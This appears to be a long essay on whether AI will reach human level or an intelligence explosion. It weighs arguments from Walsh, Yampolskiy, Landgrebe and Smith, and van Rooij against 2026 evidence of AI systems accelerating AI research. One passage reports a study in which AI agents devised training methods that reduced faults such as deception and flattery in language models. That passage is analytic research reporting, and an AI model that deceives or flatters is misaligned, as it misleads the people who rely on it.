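Walsh accused believers in the singularity of confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it. He called this the "meta-intelligence" argument and thought it was one of his strongest. Chalmers had written that if we produce a human-level AI by machine learning, we will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm soon afterwards. Walsh questioned this, because a system that learns to understand text or prove identities doesn't thereby learn how to build a better learning algorithm. Neural networks had recently become much better at recognising speech, but that had not improved the method behind them, and every improvement to that method had taken people hard work.

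Walsh thought most of the recent progress had come from larger data sets and bigger networks. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested a similar claim by training small language models on every combination of the published methods and public data sets of 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. This partly supports Walsh, though he meant more data and they measured better data.

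Walsh also used people as an example. We find it much easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general, and average scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century. The 2016 version of *The Singularity May Never Be Near* added that we use only a fraction of our brains' capabilities, which sounds like a popular myth. A later version leaves that remark out.

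Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence, by definition, beats people at everything, including AI research, so it will improve intelligence further if that is possible. He conceded that nobody knows whether it is, and called this "probably the strongest" of the objections.

Walsh's distinction works well for a speech recogniser but less well for a system whose task *is* AI research, because getting better at that task is much the same as getting better at improving AI. How much better such a system would get is an open question. Chalmers's argument depends on each increase in intelligence bringing a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system, and that could easily be false.

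### Diminishing returns

It would be false, for example, if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Walsh observed that most AI systems make quick gains at first and then get stuck. A machine might improve itself infinitely many times and still not get far. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, he wrote, the machine will never more than double its intelligence.

Suppose the first version of a system has an intelligence of 1, the second adds 1/2, the third adds 1/4, and so on. The total approaches 2 but never passes it. Yampolskiy pointed out that not all shrinking gains behave like this. If the later versions add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the gains still shrink towards zero, but the total grows without limit. This is because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, since both fractions are at least 1/4. The next four gains also add up to more than 1/2, as do the eight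 after that, and this continues forever if the number of gains in each group keeps doubling.

The last column of the table shows the steady percentage growth that believers in a singularity usually have in mind.

| Version | Each gain is half the last | Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Each version is 10% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 1.875 | 2.08 | 1.33 |
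| 10th | 1.998 | 2.93 | 2.36 |
| 100th | Just under 2 | 5.19 | About 12,500 |
| Millionth | Just under 2 | 14.39 | A number with over 41,000 digits |

So shrinking returns don't by themselves set a ceiling, and Walsh's example shows only what happens if they shrink fast enough. But the total in the third column still grows slowly, first passing 10 at version 12,367 and 20 at version 272,400,600. If each version takes as long to build as the last, Yampolskiy's series shows that a ceiling isn't inevitable but doesn't undermine Walsh's main claim that there will be no runaway growth.

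The result changes if each version takes less time to build than the last. Suppose the second version takes a year, the third six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The waiting times add up to two years, so in theory the system gets through infinitely many versions by then, and even the gains in the third column become infinite. No real machine could do this, but the example shows that to tell whether growth will run away, we need to know how quickly the improvements come as well as how large they are.

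Walsh also mentioned the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that returns diminish because the more we learn about the mind, the more specialised knowledge we need to make further progress. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin gives an example from AI research. A researcher told him work that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago now takes an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code. In a loose sense researchers became 365 times as productive, but this was only enough to keep progress roughly constant.

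### Physical limits and hard problems

Walsh's fifth argument is that intelligence may have limits, as other things do. Nothing travels faster than light, and people seem able to maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He said the limits of intelligence might not be far above us, but he didn't claim that we are near them.

In his reply, Yampolskiy accepted that limits exist but thought they might be so remote that we would never notice them. He also suggested, less convincingly, that the constants of physics might change faster than machines improve. His 2015 paper gave a better example of a limit. Computers have solved checkers completely, so extra intelligence can't help anyone play it better than a perfect program. Engineering and science are a long way from that point. Even where there is a limit, a machine could improve alarmingly fast before reaching it.

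The last argument resembles Lighthill's point about the combinatorial explosion, that the work some problems require grows faster than computers' speed. One way to find the shortest trip through a number of towns is to check every possible order. A trip through 21 towns has 21 times as many orders as a trip through 20. If computers double in speed every year, we have to wait more than four years to add the twenty-first town, and nearly seven to add the hundred-and-first. And no computer, however fast, can solve every case of an *undecidable* problem.

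Walsh admitted that AI mostly relies on heuristics, but added that for some problems even a good approximate answer is too hard to find. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. This seems right, since people face the same limits and have improved AI anyway. Yampolskiy's other suggestion, that new kinds of computer will avoid the limits, is weaker, because quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems either.

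### AI systems that do AI research

In 2016 Walsh could say that people had made all the improvements to deep learning. By 2026 this was no longer true, and anyone defending the meta-intelligence argument has to account for experiments in which AI systems design training methods.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for ways to train faults such as deception or flattery out of a small language model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again. Five agents worked on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours. The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

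For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents off with a human idea didn't help.

The contest favoured the agents. They could test and revise their methods, while the people could not, and their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure, so the agents could always tell whether they were making progress. And the aim was to make the models behave better without making them less capable, whereas Walsh was asking whether AI could make AI more intelligent.

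Another test was closer to AI building AI. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the result came close to the version Anthropic released on the same ten faults.

AI systems also write most of the code at some companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Choosing what to work on is a harder test. In cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, the company found that its model Claude Mythos would have suggested a better direction 64 per cent of the time. As Wiblin points out, it is easier to do better than people when you pick only their mistakes. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the figure was 20 per cent, and AI systems did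 the judging.

AI models' research judgement still looked weak in November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Walsh's argument has held up best on research judgement. Models have learned to improve AI where a computer can score every attempt, but have done much worse on work that requires deciding what is worth attempting.

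Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter defend a stricter version of the argument in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say today's AI cannot make itself smarter, because training fixes the numbers inside a model and the model can't change them while it runs. A smarter model requires another training run, which people start. They describe these systems fairly, but I. J. Good's argument only requires a machine to design a better successor, not to change itself.

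### Did AI cause the speed-up of 2026?

If AI were speeding up AI research, progress should be getting faster. On one measure, it got much faster in 2026. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*, and their *loss* measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

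In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

AI may have played a part in the faster decline. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI says that its coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining, and that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents finished unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. But the decline had already sped up by March, when the agents were still failing at more than three-quarters of these tasks, so they are more likely to have helped the faster decline continue than to have started it.

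A more mundane explanation fits the start of the steep line better. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could have benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a lot of unused computing power. If so, the line will flatten when that backlog runs out.

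Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Most of that progress came from later training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Kaplan (2026) also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss misses these gains. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. The sample of code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement.

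Two indexes of what OpenAI's models can do show no such break in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Whatever the reason, Walsh's remark about scales matters a good deal, since the same models seem to be improving rapidly on one scale and at a steady pace on another.

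Separate evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal data. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. As Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

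The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic's models may have had the same jump that OpenAI's had a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet.

Even if METR is right about the cause, one doubling in the pace of progress is not enough for a singularity. If AI doubles the pace of research once and then stops adding to it, capabilities will rise faster, but at a steady rate. A singularity requires the faster progress to produce AI that speeds up research again and again. A year or so of data showing one acceleration fits both possibilities. The supply of chips may determine which happens, because AI researchers, human or not, need computers for their experiments. A company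 that replaced its whole staff with AI tomorrow would have far more researchers sharing the same number of chips.

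## Do recent arguments prove that human-level AI is impossible?

Unlike Toby Walsh, some sceptics think that nobody will ever build human-level AI, and a few of them believe they can prove it.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that mathematics can't describe the human brain well enough for anyone to copy what it does. Iris van Rooij and five colleagues have published what they call a formal proof that no feasible method can learn to behave like a person from examples. Neither argument depends on souls, consciousness or Gödel's theorem. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and van Rooij and colleagues grant, at least for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation. So both groups have to explain why people can't build a machine that does what a brain already does.

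### Landgrebe and Smith's premises

Landgrebe trained as a physician and biochemist, and found that mathematical models never quite fitted his biological data. He later started building AI systems commercially, and when customers asked for chatbots, he told them that "they won't work", as he recalls in Digital Trends' *Why AI will never rule the world* (2022). Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, came out in August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT, with a second edition in 2025. According to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), they compare human-level AI to a perpetual-motion machine and think that nobody could engineer an intelligence to match even a crow's.

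Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the steps of the book's argument. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human brain.
2. To engineer a machine with human-level intelligence, people would have to write software that emulates this system.
3. To write the software, they would need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
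4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. The parts of a complex system affect one another, the system never settles down, it behaves differently in different surroundings, and the set of states it can be in keeps changing. Turbulent water is one of the simplest examples, and a conversation between two people is a much harder one. On this view, faster computers wouldn't help, because a computer can't simulate a system without a model of it.

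### Ergodicity and a losing bet

Their reason for the fourth step rests on *ergodicity*. There are two ways to find the average of something that varies. One can follow a single case for a very long time, or look at a great many cases at one moment. If a process is ergodic, both methods give the same answer. One person who rolls a die six thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will six thousand people who roll once each. In symbols, for a quantity X that changes over time,

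lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average along one history, and the right side is the average over all the histories that might have happened. More formally, a system is ergodic if its possible states can't be divided into two regions, each with nonzero probability, so that the system never crosses from one to the other. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water at rest. Over time each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so following one molecule for long enough would give the same average as a snapshot of them all. This is no longer true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

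The October 2026 essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* uses a gamble from Ole Peters to show how the average across many players can differ from one player's average over time. In each round a player tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their original wealth. That is a loss of 10 per cent over two rounds, or about 5 per cent a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949.

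For players who start with £100, the gap soon becomes absurd:

| Rounds | Average over all players | Player with equal heads and tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | About £13,150 | 52p |

After a hundred rounds, only about 14 per cent of players are ahead, but a few of them are so rich that they pull the average up. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what was likely to happen to any one player.

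### From the bet to machine learning

A machine-learning program starts with examples, each made up of an input x and the right output y. Training looks for a function f that makes the average error on those n examples small:

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. The builders then treat this average as an estimate of the error on new cases. Statistical theory supports them if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up with the same frequencies.

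Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails in human life. In their view, people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so a machine will keep encountering situations unlike those in its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use. They conclude that nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of what human intelligence produces, or build an adequate model from it.

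This reasoning has a gap, as the gamble shows. The players' wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin and the multipliers are the same in every round. A program that watched a few hundred rounds could work out the rules and then predict everything in the table. Statisticians call a process *non-stationary* if its probabilities change over time, and a process can be non-ergodic without being non-stationary. Landgrebe and Smith's formal definition of ergodicity even starts from a system whose probabilities stay fixed. They warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, but then they need an argument other than non-ergodicity to show that human life changes in ways no learner could keep up with.

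The lack of a guarantee that something will work also doesn't prove that it will fail. People who learned to drive in Leeds have no mathematical guarantee that they can drive safely in Lisbon, but most of them can.

### Universal approximation and simulated brains

Landgrebe and Smith respond to two theoretical arguments that human-level AI is possible. One is based on the *universal approximation theorems* for neural networks. By these theorems, a network with a single layer of artificial neurons between input and output can approximate any continuous function to within any margin of error across a limited range of inputs. The argument concludes that if intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, some network can match it as closely as we like.

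They reply that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and that training on a finite amount of data might never find it. This is correct, and it's a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem settles the matter. They add that the theorem covers only fixed functions on a limited range, whereas the world keeps changing. This objection is weaker, because the function can take the changes as part of its input. For example, the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes from time to time, but a fixed function could still work it out from the question and that day's newspaper.

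The other is the familiar argument that brains are physical systems, which computers can simulate. Its strongest form relies on a principle that David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith make three replies:

- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics that nobody has proved.
- To run the simulation, people would need the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain exchanges energy and information with. Nobody has these or could measure them.
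- Even an exact simulation would follow only one possible history of one brain, and would not predict an open environment.

The point about particles is a strong objection to copying a brain atom by atom, but it concerns what people can find out and doesn't settle what machines can do. Landgrebe accepted this when he told Digital Trends that with a perfect understanding of every molecule "we could probably replicate it". Smith had told University at Buffalo that AGI was beyond what is "even in principle achievable" by a machine, but by 2026 the two were writing that their view is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, since they deny only that anyone could obtain the models in practice. A perpetual-motion machine would break the laws of physics however much its builder knew, so the comparison no longer fits.

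The last reply requires too much of the simulation, since a living person also follows just one history and can't predict an open environment. A simulated person who could hold down a job and keep up a conversation would be human-level AI, even if their life soon diverged from the original's.

### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

Most AI researchers are not trying to copy a brain. Rapaport distinguishes *emulating* something, which means going through the same internal steps, from *simulating* it, which requires only the same results. Human-level AI, unlike human-like AI, needs only the same results. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin made the same point about flight: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

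The results needn't be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that people drive without it, and that the sensible comparison is the number of serious accidents. Landgrebe and Smith also complain that machines with inadequate models will miss a pun or respond blandly to a cry for help, but people do these things too. Rapaport adds that a machine might rule the world without being able to understand a pun.

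He also suggests that partial models may be necessary as well as sufficient. Every model leaves things out, because anyone who tried to attend to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. People get by on incomplete knowledge, so it isn't clear why a machine would need complete knowledge to perform as well as they do.

Rapaport also questions whether the impossibility is a mathematical one. Alan Turing's result about the *halting problem* is an example of a mathematical impossibility proof. The assumption that some program could tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop leads to a contradiction, so no future discovery can produce such a program. Landgrebe and Smith's book contains no comparable proof. They survey existing mathematics, find it inadequate, and say that a better kind would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus. For their claim that no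 such revolution is coming, they rely on the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

The argument also depends heavily on the definition of a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith, citing a textbook, define it as one that people can't model well enough to make reliable predictions for technology. This makes their fourth step true almost by definition, so they have to show that intelligence requires a complex system in this sense. The textbook itself states that "complex systems are algorithmic" and that people can understand them. Engineers also build many things that they can't analyse exactly, including steam engines and computers, which are two of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples.

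The hardest fact for them to explain is their own observation that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with the changing world, and evolution produced it without a model of anything. They could reply that evolution took an extremely long time and that engineers can't repeat it. But that would be an argument about difficulty, and people have often misjudged how difficult a piece of engineering would be.

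In 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT only appeared able to reason and plan, and that human-level AI would probably have to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who prove that no ladder can reach the moon, which may be true but doesn't rule out getting there by rocket.

### Checking their forecasts

At least one of the book's claims has since been tested. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was "impossible to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any conversation taken as a whole. A year later Rapaport judged that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies already, though without understanding them. Chatbots still make mistakes, so Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no network replies suitably in every conversation. But anyone who took their advice in 2022, or Landgrebe's earlier advice to his customers,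 would have been badly unprepared for the progress that followed.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* they make a new forecast. If people test machines on fresh, non-ergodic data that the machines have not seen and that nobody has tuned them for, the machines will fail, because they can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

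Taken literally, this claim was false before they wrote it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, and a training set of a hundred trillion tokens can contain at most 10¹⁴ of them. Even if only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences make sense, nearly all the long messages that people type into a chatbot are missing from its training data, and it usually handles them. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 were not in their training data either.

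A fairer reading is that machines will fail in situations of an unfamiliar *kind*. Smith has always accepted that they can beat people where fixed rules determine everything, as in mathematics. The ARC Prize puzzles are one attempt to test this. They require only basic ideas that young children pick up with little teaching, so test-takers can't rely on stored knowledge and have to apply a little information to new cases. But each puzzle still follows a fixed rule, and a test that would satisfy Landgrebe and Smith would have to include situations that don't, like those in a first week in a new job.

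Some evidence favours Landgrebe and Smith. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and mathematicians know the best move in every position. Bei Zhou and Søren Riis found that programs that learn by playing against themselves can become competitive at Nim and still miss the best move in many positions, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*. This weakness in a well-known method shows that good average play can hide large gaps. But the rules of Nim never change, so a changing world can't explain the programs' mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith also cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) as showing that reasoning models already fail in the way they predict. That study examined how models perform on problems of different complexity, and a complex problem can still be familiar.

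The sceptics have a stronger case when they criticise benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was for a time a standard way to compare leading models, and the best scored around 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set designed to limit such memorisation, at its release.

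Landgrebe and Smith admit that none of this proves their case. They write that a bad test can't show whether a machine has an ability or lacks it. In their own example, SWE-bench Verified, some of the faulty tests had rejected correct solutions and so made the models look worse than they were.

### A proof about learning from examples

Van Rooij and colleagues set out their proof in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

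The data consist of pairs. Each pair has a situation s, written as a string of n zeros and ones, and something a person might do in it, b. The pairs come from a distribution D, which describes how people behave. For each situation, some set of behaviours Bₛ, out of all the possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

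The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the chance that a random choice would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin above that. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, so random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.01 per cent of the time is good enough. Dr Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program, which van Rooij and colleagues write as δ(n).

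They call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia Theorem" is that it is intractable. A method is *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, which is a million when n is 100. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps would run into Lighthill's combinatorial explosion.

To prove the theorem, they use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random samples, each a string x with a single digit y, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. It sounds easy, but in 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that it is *NP-hard*. The proof of the Ingenia Theorem then goes like this:

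1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and feed its samples to the method, as if each x were a situation and each y a behaviour.
3. Run the method several times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program does better than chance.
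5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So there is no such learning method.

The claim of impossibility in the last step depends on an unproven assumption. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as any of them. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly. As Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, arguments of this type assume that P ≠ NP and that NP ⊄ BPP. The first means that computers can't quickly solve every problem in NP. The second means that they still can't if they may make random choices and occasionally be wrong. The proof needs the second assumption because the method relies on random samples. Most computer scientists believe both, so the theorem depends on assumptions that are probably true.

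Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations. In their view, building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if people could quickly build the parts and quickly join them up, they would have a quick way to build the whole. They tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". This last remark would make their conclusion very hard to refute, because every machine that passed a test would count as evidence that the test was too easy.

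### The catch in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the second step. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a description of how people behave, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, including the output of a secret code. Dr Ingenia's method only had to learn human behaviour. It might do that very well and still fail to solve a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, in which case the fourth step gives a wrong answer and there is no contradiction.

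Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn *every* distribution of the general type that includes human behaviour, and researchers have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are unlearnable. Neither result shows that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable cases. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, which may make it easier to learn. For example, people's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow the grammar of some language. Similarly, nobody knows a fast method for finding the shortest trip through the towns on every possible map, but the answer is obvious if the towns all lie along one straight road. Walsh's argument from computational complexity has the same weakness.

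Guerzhoy shows that every step of the proof works equally well if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labelling the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. Yet neural networks have labelled those photographs successfully since 2012. The proof would also imply that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Since it rules out things people have already done, it must contain a mistake.

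The difficulty of Dr Ingenia's task doesn't set a minimum for the difficulty of real engineers' work. Van Rooij and colleagues made her an idealised engineer to strengthen their result, reasoning that if the task is hopeless for someone with perfect data, it must be worse for real engineers with messy data. But they also required her method to work on every distribution, which no real engineer needs.

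One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is almost as varied as the proof requires. With pen and paper, people can carry out any procedure, including writing in a secret code, so examples of human behaviour might include data that nobody could learn from. Guerzhoy doubts this would work. If the data include the working on the paper, the procedure may become easy to learn, but if the data omit it, the task may become unreasonable. For example, a *one-time pad* scrambles a message with a random key that is used only once. No person could predict the scrambled message without the key, so a machine could fail to predict it and still be human-like.

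Van Rooij has also suggested, in a social media post, that it matters that D is restricted to distributions a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows strings of nonsense that no human would produce. Van Rooij and colleagues seem not to have published a fuller answer, although Guerzhoy's paper has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the proof.

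None of this shows that machines *can* learn to behave like people. Every learning method has built-in biases towards some kinds of pattern, and it succeeds when those biases suit the data. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs. Nobody has proved whether any method suits human behaviour as a whole. Van Rooij and colleagues are therefore right that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, which is one of the things they set out to show, and Guerzhoy agrees with them on this point.

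Even a correct proof of intractability would not completely rule out human-level AI. Fortnow's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022) describes how better algorithms, machine learning and faster hardware now help people tackle many NP-hard problems, because the cases that come up in practice are often easier than the worst ones or because a good approximate answer is enough.

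Guerzhoy also argues from human origins. If producing creatures with human-level language were intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. Anyone who believes in physics and evolution should find both hard to accept. This argument works well against the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It works less well against the Ingenia Theorem itself, because evolution didn't learn from recorded human behaviour. A defender of the theorem could reply that it may be feasible to produce a human mind, but not by the route AI companies are taking.

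Guerzhoy also sorts sceptical arguments about language models by what they claim. Some sceptics, such as Roger Penrose, think that human-level language is beyond any computer. Others think that it would take too long to compute, that networks can't represent it, or that it isn't a computational matter at all. But a surprising number are really arguing that machines can't *learn* it from a feasible amount of data. Landgrebe and Smith, whom Guerzhoy doesn't discuss, belong in this group too. They accept that a large enough network could represent the right function and that a computer could run the right model, but they deny that anyone could obtain it. People find out whether machines can learn a given ability mostly by trying.

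### "Utterly implausible"

Some sceptics don't claim to have a proof. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), accepts that "true AI" is logically possible but calls it "utterly implausible". By true AI he means something like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Samantha in *Her*. He mocks two "churches", the Singularitarians, who believe in true AI and an intelligence explosion, and the AItheists, who don't. He thinks both are mistaken, and that good philosophy is nearly always in "the boring middle".

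Even a machine that fits the description would not strictly refute Floridi, because implausible things sometimes happen. But evidence can make his judgement look better or worse.

Suppose "utterly implausible" means a chance of 1 per cent, and that chatbots as good as today's are twenty times as likely to appear in a world where someone eventually builds true AI as in a world where nobody ever does. The existence of these chatbots then raises the odds of true AI from 1:99 to 20:99, a chance of about 17 per cent. True AI would still be unlikely, but no longer utterly implausible. The figure of twenty is invented, and a sceptic may prefer a much lower one. If good chatbots are equally likely in both worlds, the figure is one and the chance stays at 1 per cent.

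Floridi can't easily choose that option, because he used a chatbot as evidence himself. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to become cleverer by talking to people on Twitter. It soon began repeating the vile things that users sent it, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. Floridi wrote that Tay had worked "no better than kitchen paper", soaking up whatever it touched, and that this was the state of AI. If he counts Tay's failure as a reason to think true AI implausible, he should also count the much better chatbots released since then as a reason to think it less so.

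Sceptics can avoid this kind of dispute by stating in advance what would change their minds. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that neither a single advance in design nor larger models alone can produce AGI, because general intelligence must meet 23 separate constraints. Bakshi adds five predictions to this argument and, for each one, names a family of benchmarks and a result that would count against it.

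## Which tasks were machines said never to manage, and what happened?

Few of the earlier sceptics said what result would prove them wrong, but some named a task that they said no machine would manage, or not for a very long time. These tasks included chess, Go, translation and original mathematics, and machines have since done well enough at all four to refute most of these sceptics. Companies promised too much on driverless cars and household robots, where the best-known sceptic has mostly been right.

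### Chess

At a party during a conference in Edinburgh in August 1968, the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, in a game of chess. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't. Donald Michie, their host, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet, as Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet*.

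Levy won his bet that no chess program would beat him in a match within ten years by defeating Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe computer, in Toronto in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The Chessprogramming wiki records that he drew the first game of the match, won the next two and lost the fourth.

In 1973 he had gone much further. PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, quotes him as writing that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". His reason was that chess programming had made no conceptual progress in more than two decades. He would have won the longer bet, but only just, because a machine called Deep Thought beat him in 1989. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

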